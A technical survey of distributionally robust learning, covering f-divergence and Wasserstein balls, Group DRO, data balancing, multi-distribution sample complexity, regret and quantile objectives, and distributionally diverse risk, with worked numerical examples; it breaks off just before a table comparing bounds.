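A shrinking radius protects against sampling error but not against a test distribution that differs from $p$, because that difference stays the same however many examples the learner collects. To cover this shift, the radius must include an allowance for it. If the sample is within $a$ of $p$ and the test distribution is within $b$ of $p$, then by the triangle inequality a ball of radius $a + b$ around the sample contains the test distribution. Azizian and colleagues show that guarantees without the $n^{-1/d}$ penalty can also cover shifts at test time.

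### Under zero-one loss, f-divergence balls change nothing

Hu, Niu and colleagues raise a serious objection to using f-divergence balls in classification. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), they prove that, under zero-one loss, robust risk ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate under $p$. If the lowest robust risk is below 1, the classifier that attains it also has the lowest error rate, so the learner could have found it without DRO.

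The reason is that an f-divergence depends only on density ratios, so all that matters about an error region is its probability. In more detail, suppose that $q$ gives $E$ a total probability of $s$. Because $\varphi$ is convex, spreading that probability over $E$ in proportion to $p$, and doing the same outside $E$, cannot increase the divergence. The largest achievable $s$ therefore solves

$$p(E)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{s}{p(E)}\right) + \big(1-p(E)\big)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{1-s}{1-p(E)}\right) \;\leq\; \rho.$$

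This depends on $E$ only through $p(E)$, and a larger $p(E)$ allows a larger $s$, up to 1. CVaR behaves the same way, because under zero-one loss it equals the smaller of $p(E)/\alpha$ and 1.

The previous section's two classifiers, one wrong in the corner and the other in a small patch near the centre, have the same error rate under $p$, so both have a worst-case risk of 0.22 over a KL ball of radius 1. Over a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05, the classifier that is wrong near the centre has the higher worst-case risk, about 0.30 against 0.22, even though its error region is much smaller, because probability can be moved into it from all sides.

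The result also means that someone who chooses training settings by robust error rate on a validation set, using an f-divergence ball, will choose the settings with the lowest ordinary error rate.

### Surrogate losses

Learners rarely train on zero-one loss. They use a surrogate such as the logistic loss, which varies with how confidently the model is right or wrong. Robust training then does lead to a different model from the one ordinary training gives, but Hu and colleagues doubt that this helps. They show that, for a model with a single numerical output, any solution of robust training on the sample is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss. With KL divergence and $\lambda = 1$, for instance, an example with a loss of 3 has $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of one with a loss of 1. A mislabelled example tends to have a high loss throughout training, so it gets a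 lot of weight.

In an experiment with linear classifiers on eight data sets, using a KL ball of radius 0.5, robust training had a higher error rate than ordinary training on all eight, averaged over 50 random splits, though on one the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. Ranking classifiers by robust error rate gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error rate, so robust training also had a higher robust error rate.

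They also prove that if the class of models is unlimited and the learner knows the training distribution exactly, robust training gives the same predictions as the best possible classifier for $p$. This theorem seems less damaging, because that classifier is still the best one under covariate shift. Farnia and Tse note that the best prediction at an input depends only on the distribution of outputs at that input, so it stays the best when the distribution of inputs changes. The choice of training objective matters when the model class is too limited, or the data too few, to get every input right.

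Hu and colleagues accept that robust training can work as intended for regression, where the training loss is usually also the loss that matters in use, if the data contain no outliers. Duchi and Namkoong report gains on difficult subpopulations in several tasks, with moderately worse average performance, and Levy and colleagues found that DRO generalised better than ordinary training in both of their experiments. The evidence from classification is therefore mixed. The equivalence theorem rules out an advantage in the robust error rate over an f-divergence ball, but a steeper loss may still happen to improve accuracy on a particular subpopulation.

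### Restricting the family

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the freedom to reweight every example separately. They instead reweight whole groups of examples that the user specifies, an approach related to Group DRO. Farnia and Tse use a family of distributions that keeps the distribution of inputs fixed and requires certain averages of inputs and outputs to match the data. Minimising the largest zero-one loss over this family gives a new linear classifier, which they call the maximum entropy machine. The equivalence is thus a property of f-divergence balls and need not hold for other families, even under zero-one loss. However, Farnia and Tse's family allows for uncertainty about the labels but not for covariate shift.

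Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong study covariate shift in latent covariate mixtures, where the training inputs come from a mixture of unknown subpopulations and the relation between inputs and labels is the same in all of them. They aim to do well on every subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha$. To do this, they apply CVaR to the average loss at each input. Applying it to individual losses is too cautious when labels are noisy, because it singles out examples whose losses are high by chance.

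A line through the origin, fitted to data with 15% of the points on the left, illustrates the difference between CVaR of individual losses and CVaR of average losses. The points on the right are noisy and slope upwards, while those on the left slope the other way without noise. Ordinary training fits the right and has an average error of 1 on the left. CVaR of individual losses mostly selects noisy points on the right, so it also neglects the left. CVaR of the average losses selects the points on the left and leads to a nearly flat line with similar errors on both sides.

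If each input has exactly one correct output, as in this report's set-up, the two versions coincide, and under zero-one loss the objection of Hu and colleagues applies to both. A learner usually has only one label per input, so it cannot observe the average loss there. Duchi and colleagues therefore require weights to change gradually, so that nearby inputs have similar weights. This restriction answers the objection because it makes the location of errors matter again. A learner can give extra weight to a region where every prediction is wrong, but hardly any to the same number of errors scattered among correct predictions.

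The error term in the guarantee shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $n$ training examples with $d$ input variables, so with eight variables, halving it takes 512 times as much data. Duchi and colleagues suspect that the guarantee is pessimistic, since their method worked well in higher dimensions than the guarantee would suggest. If several people can label each input, the average loss for that input becomes observable and the error shrinks as $n^{-1/2} + m^{-1/2}$, with $m$ labels for each of $n$ inputs.

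### Choosing the radius

Every family described here has a parameter that someone must set. The level $\alpha$ of CVaR is the share of the population in the smallest group to protect, but a divergence of 1 nat or a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 is harder to interpret for a hospital. Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of divergence and radius an important open question. As a heuristic, they suggest splitting the training data into validation sets that differ systematically, for example by label or by size of loss, and choosing the settings that do well across them. This heuristic relies on variation within the data to represent future shifts, which may be larger or of another kind.

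Methods can perform poorly if they are trained to protect the wrong fraction of the data. In a simulation, Duchi and colleagues trained several methods to protect the worst 15% of the data, then tested them on the worst 5%. Only one version of their own method gave reasonable results.

When the ball only needs to allow for sampling error, its radius can be chosen by a statistical rule. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) reviews several such rules for KL balls. For 10 categories of input and a sample of 1,000 examples, a large-sample approximation gives a radius of about 0.0085 nats for a ball that contains the true distribution 95% of the time. A bound that holds for every sample size gives about 0.072 nats, over eight times as much. The paper also notes that a smaller ball can still give a valid upper bound on the expected loss, even though it may hardly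 ever contain the true distribution, much as in Le and Malick's result.

Other recent work sets the radius by experiment. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a purchasing problem in which running short costs 20 times as much per unit as ordering. It increases the radius until the robust objective is an upper bound on the cost in a target share of trials, rather than choosing the radius with the lowest validation loss. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) replaces the single radius with several, and tunes them by simulating samples from candidate distributions and measuring how far each sample is from the distribution it was drawn from. Both procedures estimate the distance between a sample and its underlying distribution, but they can't estimate how far next year's patients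 will differ from this year's, because the sample contains no information about that.

Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, do not use a radius. They object that it comes from outside the problem, and that the worst distribution in a ball often doesn't correspond to anything recognisable. Instead, the user lists plausible input distributions, such as those of different hospitals, and plausible ways of labelling, such as those of different experts. The family contains every mixture of the resulting combinations. Since expected risk is linear in the distribution, its largest value always occurs at one of the listed combinations, so the learner only has to compare a finite number of risks. One can also measure the family's size as the largest difference between the probabilities that any two of its members assign to the same event. However, the user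 has to name the distributions in advance.

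## What if the possible test distributions are known groups or domains?

Examples often come with a record of the hospital, camera or website that produced them, and these sources give the list of distributions that Venkatesh and colleagues ask for. A learner can then guard against changes in how common each source is, without choosing a divergence or a radius. Researchers call these sources groups, environments or domains, though "domain" is easily confused with the input domain $\mathcal{X}$.

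### The worst mixture is a single group

Let $P_1, \dots, P_m$ be the distributions of $m$ groups, and let $R_g(f)$ be the expected risk of a model in group $g$. The family of test distributions contains every mixture of the groups, with weights $w_g$ that are at least zero and sum to 1. Its robust risk is

$$\sup_{w} \sum_{g=1}^{m} w_g R_g(f) = \max_{g} R_g(f).$$

As in the method of Venkatesh and colleagues, the maximum risk occurs on a single distribution, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. If a diagnostic model has error rates of 2%, 5% and 12% in three hospitals, its error rate on any mix of their patients is at most 12%.

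Hu and colleagues' objection to f-divergence balls doesn't apply to this family, even under zero-one loss. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, and two classifiers both have an overall error rate of 2%. The first errs equally often in both groups, so its worst-group error rate is 2%. The second makes all its mistakes in the small group, so its worst-group error rate is 20%.

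The guarantee applies only to mixtures of the groups. For example, if one group's inputs are spread evenly over the left half of the unit square and the other's over the right half, the classifier that fails in a corner of the left half has error rates of 2% and 0%, so its worst-group risk is 0.02. But it is always wrong on a test distribution spread evenly over that corner, which is not a mixture of the two groups. Using smaller groups would reveal the failure, but each group would contain fewer examples.

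*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) shows that group DRO, which minimises the largest group risk, can fail when the test source is not a mixture of the training sources. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. Red digits belonged to the lower class 80% of the time in one training source and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test source. Any mixture of the training sources keeps that figure between 80% and 90%. The digit's shape predicts the class correctly 75% of the time in every source, so a learner that minimises the largest training risk should rely on colour. Group DRO's accuracy on the test source was at most 29%, about the same as ordinary training, while a network trained on grey digits reached 72%. The relation between colour and class reverses in the test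 source, so the change goes beyond covariate shift.

### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied Group DRO to large neural networks. They defined the groups based on a suspected shortcut. In their Waterbirds data, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, so a network can do well by using the background. Combining each label with each background gives four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training examples. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" suggest a contradiction.

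If each input has one correct output, the input determines both the label and the background. A change in group sizes is then a covariate shift.

The algorithm starts with equal weights on the groups. At each step it draws a group $g$ at random and an example from that group, and computes the loss $\ell$. It then updates the group's weight and the model's coefficients $\theta$:

$$w_g \leftarrow w_g\, e^{\eta \ell}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, w_g \nabla \ell,$$

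rescaling the weights to sum to 1 between the two updates. The constants $\eta$ and $\eta_\theta$ control the size of the steps. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and the algorithm draws ten examples from each of two groups, with losses of 2 in one and 0.1 in the other. The harder group then has about 6.7 times the weight of the easier one. An earlier algorithm instead picked out the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the gap to the lowest achievable worst-group loss shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$ after $T$ steps. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the proof does not cover their experiments.

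With standard settings, Group DRO made little difference to worst-group accuracy on two of the three data sets. It stayed at 41.1% on CelebA and rose only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds it rose from 60.0% to 76.9%. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, and the errors in small groups appeared only on new examples. If a network has zero loss on every training example, its average loss and its worst-group loss are both zero, so reweighting the groups can't reduce either.

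Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting the data perfectly, either by ending training early or by penalising large coefficients 1,000 to 10,000 times as heavily as usual. With the heavy penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.7% for Group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training. That comparison favours Group DRO, because under ordinary training a network that cannot fit all the data loses accuracy mainly on the small groups. The table gives a fairer comparison, in which the researchers tuned each method separately. It shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

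| Data | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowers average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Some of the gain on Waterbirds comes from an allowance for overfitting, which adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. With $C = 2$, which worked best on Waterbirds, the allowance adds 0.27 to the loss of the group with 56 examples and 0.03 to that of the largest group, which has 3,498. In a separate comparison, the allowance raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by about 3 points.

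### Does simple balancing do as well?

Sampling the groups equally, with weights that stay fixed during training, achieves most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some fixed reweighting of the data has the Group DRO model among its solutions, but finding those weights requires solving the DRO problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist.

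Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested balancing more thoroughly in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They used the same three data sets and CivilComments, a collection of online comments to classify as toxic or not. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four data sets, was 73.5% for ordinary training, 80.5% for Group DRO, 78.4% for equal sampling and 78.8% for subsampling, which discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest.

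Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% against 68.9% for subsampling. On the other three data sets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling also uses little data. On Waterbirds it keeps only 224 of 4,795 examples, 56 from each of four groups, and still had the highest score of any method.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its shortcut is minor. Only about 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Balancing removes the shortcut completely but discards about 96% of the data, which does more harm than good. Group DRO can keep all the data and shift the group weights only as far as the losses require.

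Subsampling is also less sensitive to regularisation. When only weak regularisation was allowed, its average score fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for equal sampling. Weights have little effect on a network that fits every example, but removing examples changes what the network fits.

All of these methods need group labels at some stage. Even ordinary training needs them if the user chooses settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered the worst-group score by 14.9 points for Group DRO and 10.4 points for subsampling. A method that balanced only the classes, and so used no group labels in training, reached 76.2% when the validation set had group labels. A user with a limited budget for group labels should probably label the validation set first.

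### Random forests

The benefit of minimising the largest risk also depends on the type of model. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which divides the inputs into regions and predicts one number per region. In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026) grow the trees as usual, then recompute only the numbers to minimise the largest mean squared error over the sources. The recomputation is a convex problem, so standard solvers can find the optimum.

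In one simulation, three sources had different relations between input and output. Recomputing the numbers reduced the largest mean squared error from 24.9 to 16.8, close to the theoretical minimum of 16.6, but raised the error over all the data from 12.8 to 13.7. Also choosing the regions to reduce the largest risk lowered the largest error to 16.5, but took 39 seconds instead of one.

Freni and colleagues also predicted house prices in the 25 largest Californian counties of the 1990 census. They trained on 20 counties and measured the largest error over the other five, repeating this until every county had been in a test set. The test counties need not be mixtures of the training counties, so the guarantee may not apply. The modified forest's largest error was still lower than an ordinary forest's in four of the five tests, and three of those differences were statistically significant.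 In the other test, its largest error was 0.65, against 0.53 for the ordinary forest. Group DRO with a neural network did worse than the ordinary forest in all five.

The modified forest did better in 126 of 200 random choices of five test counties. The reported p-value is 0.0001, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the test sets all come from the same 25 counties and so overlap heavily.

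### How many samples does each extra distribution cost?

A learner that can decide where to collect its next example may need far fewer examples in total. In multi-distribution learning, there are $k$ unknown distributions, and at each step the learner chooses one of them and receives a labelled example from it. The aim is a model $\hat f$ whose largest risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any candidate in a class $\mathcal{H}$ achieves:

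$$\max_{i \leq k} R_i(\hat f) \;\leq\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \max_{i \leq k} R_i(f) + \varepsilon.$$

The VC dimension $d$ measures the difficulty of the class. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 999 input variables and a constant term, $d$ is 1,000.

Learning one distribution takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so learning all $k$ separately takes $dk/\varepsilon^2$. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, prove that $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough with adaptive sampling, up to logarithmic factors. Haghtalab and colleagues had shown in 2022 that no learner can do better, but their method needed an extra $dk/\varepsilon$ examples. Awasthi and colleagues removed that term in 2023, but the number of examples their method needs grows faster as $\varepsilon$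 shrinks. They posed the optimal rate as an open problem. The last column of the table ignores constants and logarithms and uses $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

| Method | Order of sample size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learning | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 40 million |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2 + dk/\varepsilon$ | 2.4 million |
| Awasthi and colleagues | $d/\varepsilon^4 + k/\varepsilon^2$ | 160 million |
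| Zhang and colleagues | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 440,000 |

A single distribution would take 400,000 examples on the same scale, so the other 99 add only 10%. Roughly speaking, the learner uses $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples once to find good candidates, and then $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples per distribution to measure how well those candidates do on it.

The algorithm is a repeated game that resembles Group DRO. In each round, the learner finds the candidate with the lowest empirical risk on the current mixture of distributions, and an adversary then raises the weights of the distributions on which that candidate does badly. Drawing a new sample in every round would take too many examples, so the algorithm reuses old ones and draws more from a distribution only when its weight rises well above its previous peak. The difficult part of the proof is showing that these peaks add up to no more than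 a logarithmic factor.

Peng's *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) solved the problem at about the same time, but its rate is worse by a factor of $(k/\varepsilon)^{o(1)}$, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $k/\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues note that Peng's method can take exponential time, whereas theirs needs only a routine for minimising empirical risk.

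The method that achieves this saving returns a model that chooses at random among the candidates from the different rounds, so the guarantee applies to its average over these choices. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner that must return a single candidate from the class needs on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples for some problems, which is no better than separate learning. A hospital that wants the same patient to get the same diagnosis every time may not accept a randomised model.

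Adaptive sampling is also impractical if each new request for data takes months. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) bounds the number of examples needed when the learner can revise its sampling plan only a fixed number of times. The bound covers the easier case where some candidate is perfect on every distribution. In that case, about $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough if revisions are unlimited, which is 22,000 in the example.

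### Regret: allowing for groups that are harder

The largest risk can be a poor objective when some groups are harder to predict than others. Suppose hospital A's labels are so unreliable that no model can get an error rate below 30% there, while the best model for hospital B has an error rate of 2%. One model has error rates of 30% at A and 25% at B, and another has 31% at A and 3% at B. Minimising the largest risk selects the first model, although its error rate is only one percentage point lower at A and is 22 points higher at B.

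Regret subtracts the best achievable risk in each group:

$$\text{Reg}_g(f) = R_g(f) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_g(h).$$

The largest regret is 23 points for the model that does badly at B and 1 point for the other, so minimising the largest regret selects the more sensible model. Freni and colleagues credit Agarwal and Zhang (2022) with introducing this criterion to DRO. If every input has one correct output and the model class contains a perfect model, the best achievable risk is zero and regret equals ordinary risk. The distinction between regret and risk matters when labels are noisy or the model class is too limited.

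Freni and colleagues prove that the largest regret over all mixtures is also attained on a single group. On a mixture, one model has to serve every group, so the best achievable risk is at least the weighted average of the groups' separate best risks. Regret on the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the groups' regrets, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

For regression, the regret guarantee also covers some distributions that are not mixtures of the training sources. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in every source, and the average output at each input in a new source is a weighted average of those in the training sources, with the same weights at every input. If the class of models contains all such weighted averages, the regret in the new source is no higher than the largest training regret. The same bound can fail for mean squared error, because the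 new source may have noisier labels than any training source.

In practice, the learner has to estimate the best achievable risk for each group, usually by training a separate model on that group. For a small group, this estimate may be far too high, so the group appears to have little regret even though a better model was possible.

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they decide how much training text to take from web pages, books, code and other sources. Some kinds of text are harder to predict however good the model is, so a high loss alone does not mean the model needs more of them. *DoReMi* (Xie et al., 2023) trains a small reference model on the original mixture of sources, then trains a second small model with Group DRO, using its excess loss over the reference model. It averages the group weights from this second run and uses them as the mixture for training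 a large model in the ordinary way. The excess loss only approximates regret, because the reference model is not the best possible model for each source.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture for one with 8 billion. The larger model's average accuracy on tasks with a few worked examples was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture, and it reached the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. But Chen and colleagues (2024) later found in *Aioli* that no existing method of choosing mixtures, including DoReMi, consistently beat equal shares for all sources. They measured average performance, though, which Group DRO is not designed to improve.

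### Good performance on most sources

The maximum also gives a single unusual source full control over training. Eastwood and colleagues suppose that the training sources and future sources are independent draws from one distribution over sources. Instead of the largest risk, they minimise a quantile, the level $t$ that a source's risk stays below with a chosen probability $\beta$:

$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e}\big(R_e(f) \leq t\big) \geq \beta.$$

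With $\beta = 0.9$, the model should have a risk of at most $t$ in nine out of ten hospitals. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ gives the median risk, and $\beta = 1$ gives the worst case, except for sources that never occur. Unlike CVaR, the quantile doesn't limit how high the risk can be in the remaining hospitals.

The learner sees only a few sources, so it has to estimate the distribution of risks. Eastwood and colleagues replace each observed risk with a small bell curve and add the curves together, which allows for future risks above the largest one observed. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the estimated quantile depends increasingly on the spread of the risks, and training favours models that do equally well across the training sources. On the coloured digits, this led the network to use shape, and it reached 71.4% accuracy on the test source when it began with some ordinary training, but only 53.4%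 from a random start. Equal performance across the training sources was useful because shape remained equally informative in the test source, but a learner cannot in general establish this from two training sources.

A larger test used photographs of animals from camera traps, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. Training for the 90% quantile reduced the loss at that quantile from 2.73 under ordinary training to 1.81, and the highest loss from 5.25 to 4.48. With group DRO, these losses were 3.36 and 5.54, both worse than under ordinary training. But training for a given quantile did not always give the best result at that quantile. The model trained for the 90% quantile did better at the 75% quantile than the model trained for the 75% quantile.

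It also had a lower average loss than ordinary training, 0.98 against 1.31, even though ordinary training directly optimizes the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few, or that the test cameras may be harder than the training ones. If the test cameras are harder, the data violate the assumption behind the method.

In a test on molecules, with more than 43,000 test groups, ordinary training and quantile training had similar average losses, 0.051 and 0.053. Training for the 99% quantile reduced the loss at that quantile only from 0.49 to 0.46, but cut the highest loss from 16.0 to 7.2. The groups had fewer than four molecules on average, so the highest loss depends on very few examples. The quantiles reported for Group DRO in this test are identical to those for the camera traps, which must be a copying error, so they can't be used to compare Group DRO with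 the other methods.

Even when the assumption holds, checking a high quantile takes far more sources than the four or six that many benchmarks have. The formula for a clean test in an earlier section applies here, with hospitals in place of inputs. A tester needs 29 fresh hospitals to be 95% confident that at least 90% of hospitals have a risk no higher than the largest one observed, and 299 to have the same confidence about 99% of hospitals.

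Eastwood and colleagues concede that the assumption of independent draws is "rarely true in practice", since hospitals share funders and suppliers. They propose selecting 100 American hospitals at random, training on their data and deploying the model in all American hospitals. Random selection would make the sample representative of current American hospitals, but it would not protect against later changes or use in another country. For example, if the hospitals where the model does badly become three times as common, the share of failures can rise from 10% to 30%.

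### Predicting a set of labels

If the right answer differs between sources, a model that must give a single answer cannot be right in all of them. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) lets the model return several labels. For example, a diagnostic model could list three possible diseases, and it might be required to list each disease for at least 90% of the patients who have it. The learner tries to meet the requirement in as many sources as possible while keeping the lists short, because listing every disease would always meet the requirement but be useless.

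Whether success on the training sources carries over to new ones can depend on the number of input variables. Suppose that a model uses a separate linear classifier for each label to decide whether to include that label. With a single input variable, enough training sources guarantee similar performance on new ones. With two or more variables and no restrictions on the sources, no number of training sources gives this guarantee for all such models at once. The classifiers are simple, but each source is an entire probability distribution, and distributions can differ in unlimited ways.

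Restricting the sources makes a guarantee possible. Tsibulsky and colleagues assume that the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution whose mean and overall scale can vary between sources, but whose shape is otherwise fixed. If a linear model meets the requirement in every training source, it then fails in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new ones, with probability at least $1-\delta$, given on the order of

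$$\frac{L^2\big(d + \log(L/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

training sources, for $L$ labels and $d$ input variables. For two labels, ten variables, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 5,500 sources, ignoring the constant. Few studies could include so many hospitals. The number is more realistic when each source is a patient with records from several visits, which is one of the applications that Tsibulsky and colleagues have in mind.

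## What is distributionally diverse risk?

Loukas and colleagues propose distributionally diverse (DD) risk, which is the largest expected risk over all sufficiently spread-out distributions on the domain, however little they resemble the training data. Group DRO needs a list of sources, and a ball around the training distribution helps only if future inputs resemble the training data. DD risk is meant for users who have no such list and can't assume that resemblance. For example, a company might sell a diagnostic model to clinics knowing only that their patients' test results stay within certain ranges and vary a good deal.

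The proposal first appeared in a 2024 preprint. Loukas and colleagues then presented it under a shorter title in a talk at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. ML Anthology's *Wagstaff, Edward*, a list of one co-author's papers, includes only the workshop version. There seems to be little independent follow-up work, so most of the available evidence comes from the paper's own proofs and experiments.

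### The entropy condition

Let $\mathcal{Q}_\gamma$ be the set of distributions $q$ on the domain that satisfy

$$H(q) \;\geq\; H(u) - \gamma.$$

The DD risk of a model is its largest expected risk over this family:

$$r_{\text{dd}}(f;\gamma) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}_\gamma} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\ell(f(x), f^*(x))\big].$$

The entropy gap $\gamma$ limits how far, in nats, a test distribution's entropy may fall below that of the uniform distribution $u$. At $\gamma = 0$ only $u$ qualifies, and DD risk equals expected risk under $u$. A distribution that is uniform over a fraction $v$ of the domain has entropy $\log(1/v)$ below that of $u$. A test distribution can therefore be uniform over any 37% of the domain when $\gamma = 1$, and over any 10% when $\gamma = 2.3$.

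Loukas and colleagues chose entropy because they want to measure performance on varied natural inputs rather than on adversarial examples. A distribution concentrated around one carefully chosen input has very low entropy, so a moderate $\gamma$ excludes it.

They also cite an empirical reason, that high entropy in the training and test data strongly predicts performance under distribution shift. Their source is *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), for which Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab trained about 12,000 image classifiers and looked for quantities that predict accuracy on new kinds of images. The paper lists "predictive entropy" as one of the good predictors. This term usually means the spread of a model's predicted class probabilities, a property of the outputs. If it has that meaning here, the finding gives little support to a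 condition on the entropy of the inputs, and the case for the condition rests on the first reason.

The user also has to specify the domain. Loukas and colleagues suggest using prior knowledge of the task when data are limited, and using the set of all natural objects for models trained on very broad data. Test inputs should fall inside the domain with probability close to 1. If 2% of a clinic's patients fall outside it, the model could be wrong on all of them, which can raise the guaranteed error rate by as much as 2 percentage points.

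At the other extreme, Loukas and colleagues state that DD risk approaches worst-case risk as $\gamma$ grows, because the family then includes distributions concentrated arbitrarily close to the worst input. This limit holds if the high losses fill some volume, however small. It fails for a classifier that is wrong at only one point of the unit square. The worst-case risk is then 1, but the DD risk is 0 for every $\gamma$, because a distribution with finite entropy cannot put any probability on a single point.

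### A KL ball with a different centre

On a bounded domain, $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,u) = H(u) - H(q)$, so the entropy condition is the same as

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, u) \;\leq\; \gamma.$$

DD risk is therefore the robust risk over a KL ball of radius $\gamma$, and the formula for such balls applies with $u$ in place of $p$. Loukas and colleagues present their measure as a departure from DRO, which usually guards against distributions near the training data. Mathematically, the difference is that the ball is centred on $u$ instead of $p$.

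Moving the center of the KL ball from $p$ to $u$ can change a classifier's risk. Of the two unit-square classifiers, the first fails in the corner, on 1% of the area, and the second fails in the central patch, on about 0.1%. Both have a risk of 0.22 over a KL ball of radius 1 around $p$. Over a ball of the same radius around $u$, the risk is 0.36 for the first and 0.22 for the second. The first classifier's risk around $u$ is 0.36 even if $p$ gives the corner no probability, in which case the risk over any KL ball around $p$ does not reflect the fault.

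The drawback is that the DD risk depends on which distribution counts as uniform, and that depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the only input is a concentration between 1 and 100, and a classifier is wrong for concentrations between 1 and 2. This interval makes up 1% of the domain on the ordinary scale and 15% on a logarithmic scale, which laboratories often prefer for concentrations. At $\gamma = 1$, the DD risk is 0.36 on the ordinary scale and 0.78 on the logarithmic one, though the classifier and its errors are the same. A ball around $p$ does not have this problem, because changing the scale does not change the KL divergence between two distributions.

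### The exact value for zero-one loss

Under zero-one loss, the DD risk is the most probability that a distribution in the family can put on the error region. Among distributions that put a given probability $\varepsilon$ there, the one with the highest entropy is flat inside the error region and flat outside it, with a jump at the boundary. Write $r$ for the uniform risk $r_{\text{exp}}(f;u)$, which is the share of the domain's volume that the error region fills. The entropy gap of the flat distribution is then the expression already derived for KL balls, with $r$ in place of $p(E)$:

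$$\text{kl}(\varepsilon \,\|\, r) = \varepsilon \log\frac{\varepsilon}{r} + (1-\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-r}.$$

Hence

$$r_{\text{dd}}(f;\gamma) = \max\big\{\varepsilon \leq 1 \,:\, \text{kl}(\varepsilon\,\|\,r) \leq \gamma\big\}.$$

For the classifier that fails in the corner, $r = 0.01$, and the solution at $\gamma = 1$ is $\varepsilon \approx 0.357$. Under the worst distribution, the corner is about 36 times as common as under $u$, and everything else is about 35% less common.

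The DD risk reaches 1 when the family includes the distribution spread evenly over the error region alone. That distribution's gap is $\text{kl}(1\,\|\,r) = \log(1/r)$, so the DD risk is 1 whenever $r \geq e^{-\gamma}$. For $\gamma = 1$, the threshold is about 0.37. A uniform risk below this threshold guarantees only that the DD risk is less than 1. For example, a classifier with a uniform risk of 0.33 has a DD risk of 0.98.

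### How tight are the published bounds?

Loukas and colleagues prove upper bounds on this value, the simplest of which is

$$r_{\text{dd}}(f;\gamma) \;\leq\; \min\left\{\frac{\gamma + \log 2}{-\log r},\;\; r + \sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{2}}\right\}.$$

The additive bound, $r + \sqrt{\gamma/2}$, follows from Pinsker's inequality, which here gives $\text{kl}(\varepsilon\,\|\,r) \geq 2(\varepsilon - r)^2$. For the logarithmic bound, note that $\text{kl}(\varepsilon\,\|\,r)$ is convex in $\varepsilon$, so it lies above each of its tangent lines. Replacing the curve with its tangent at $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and simplifying gives the bound. The table compares both bounds with the exact value for $r = 0.01$.

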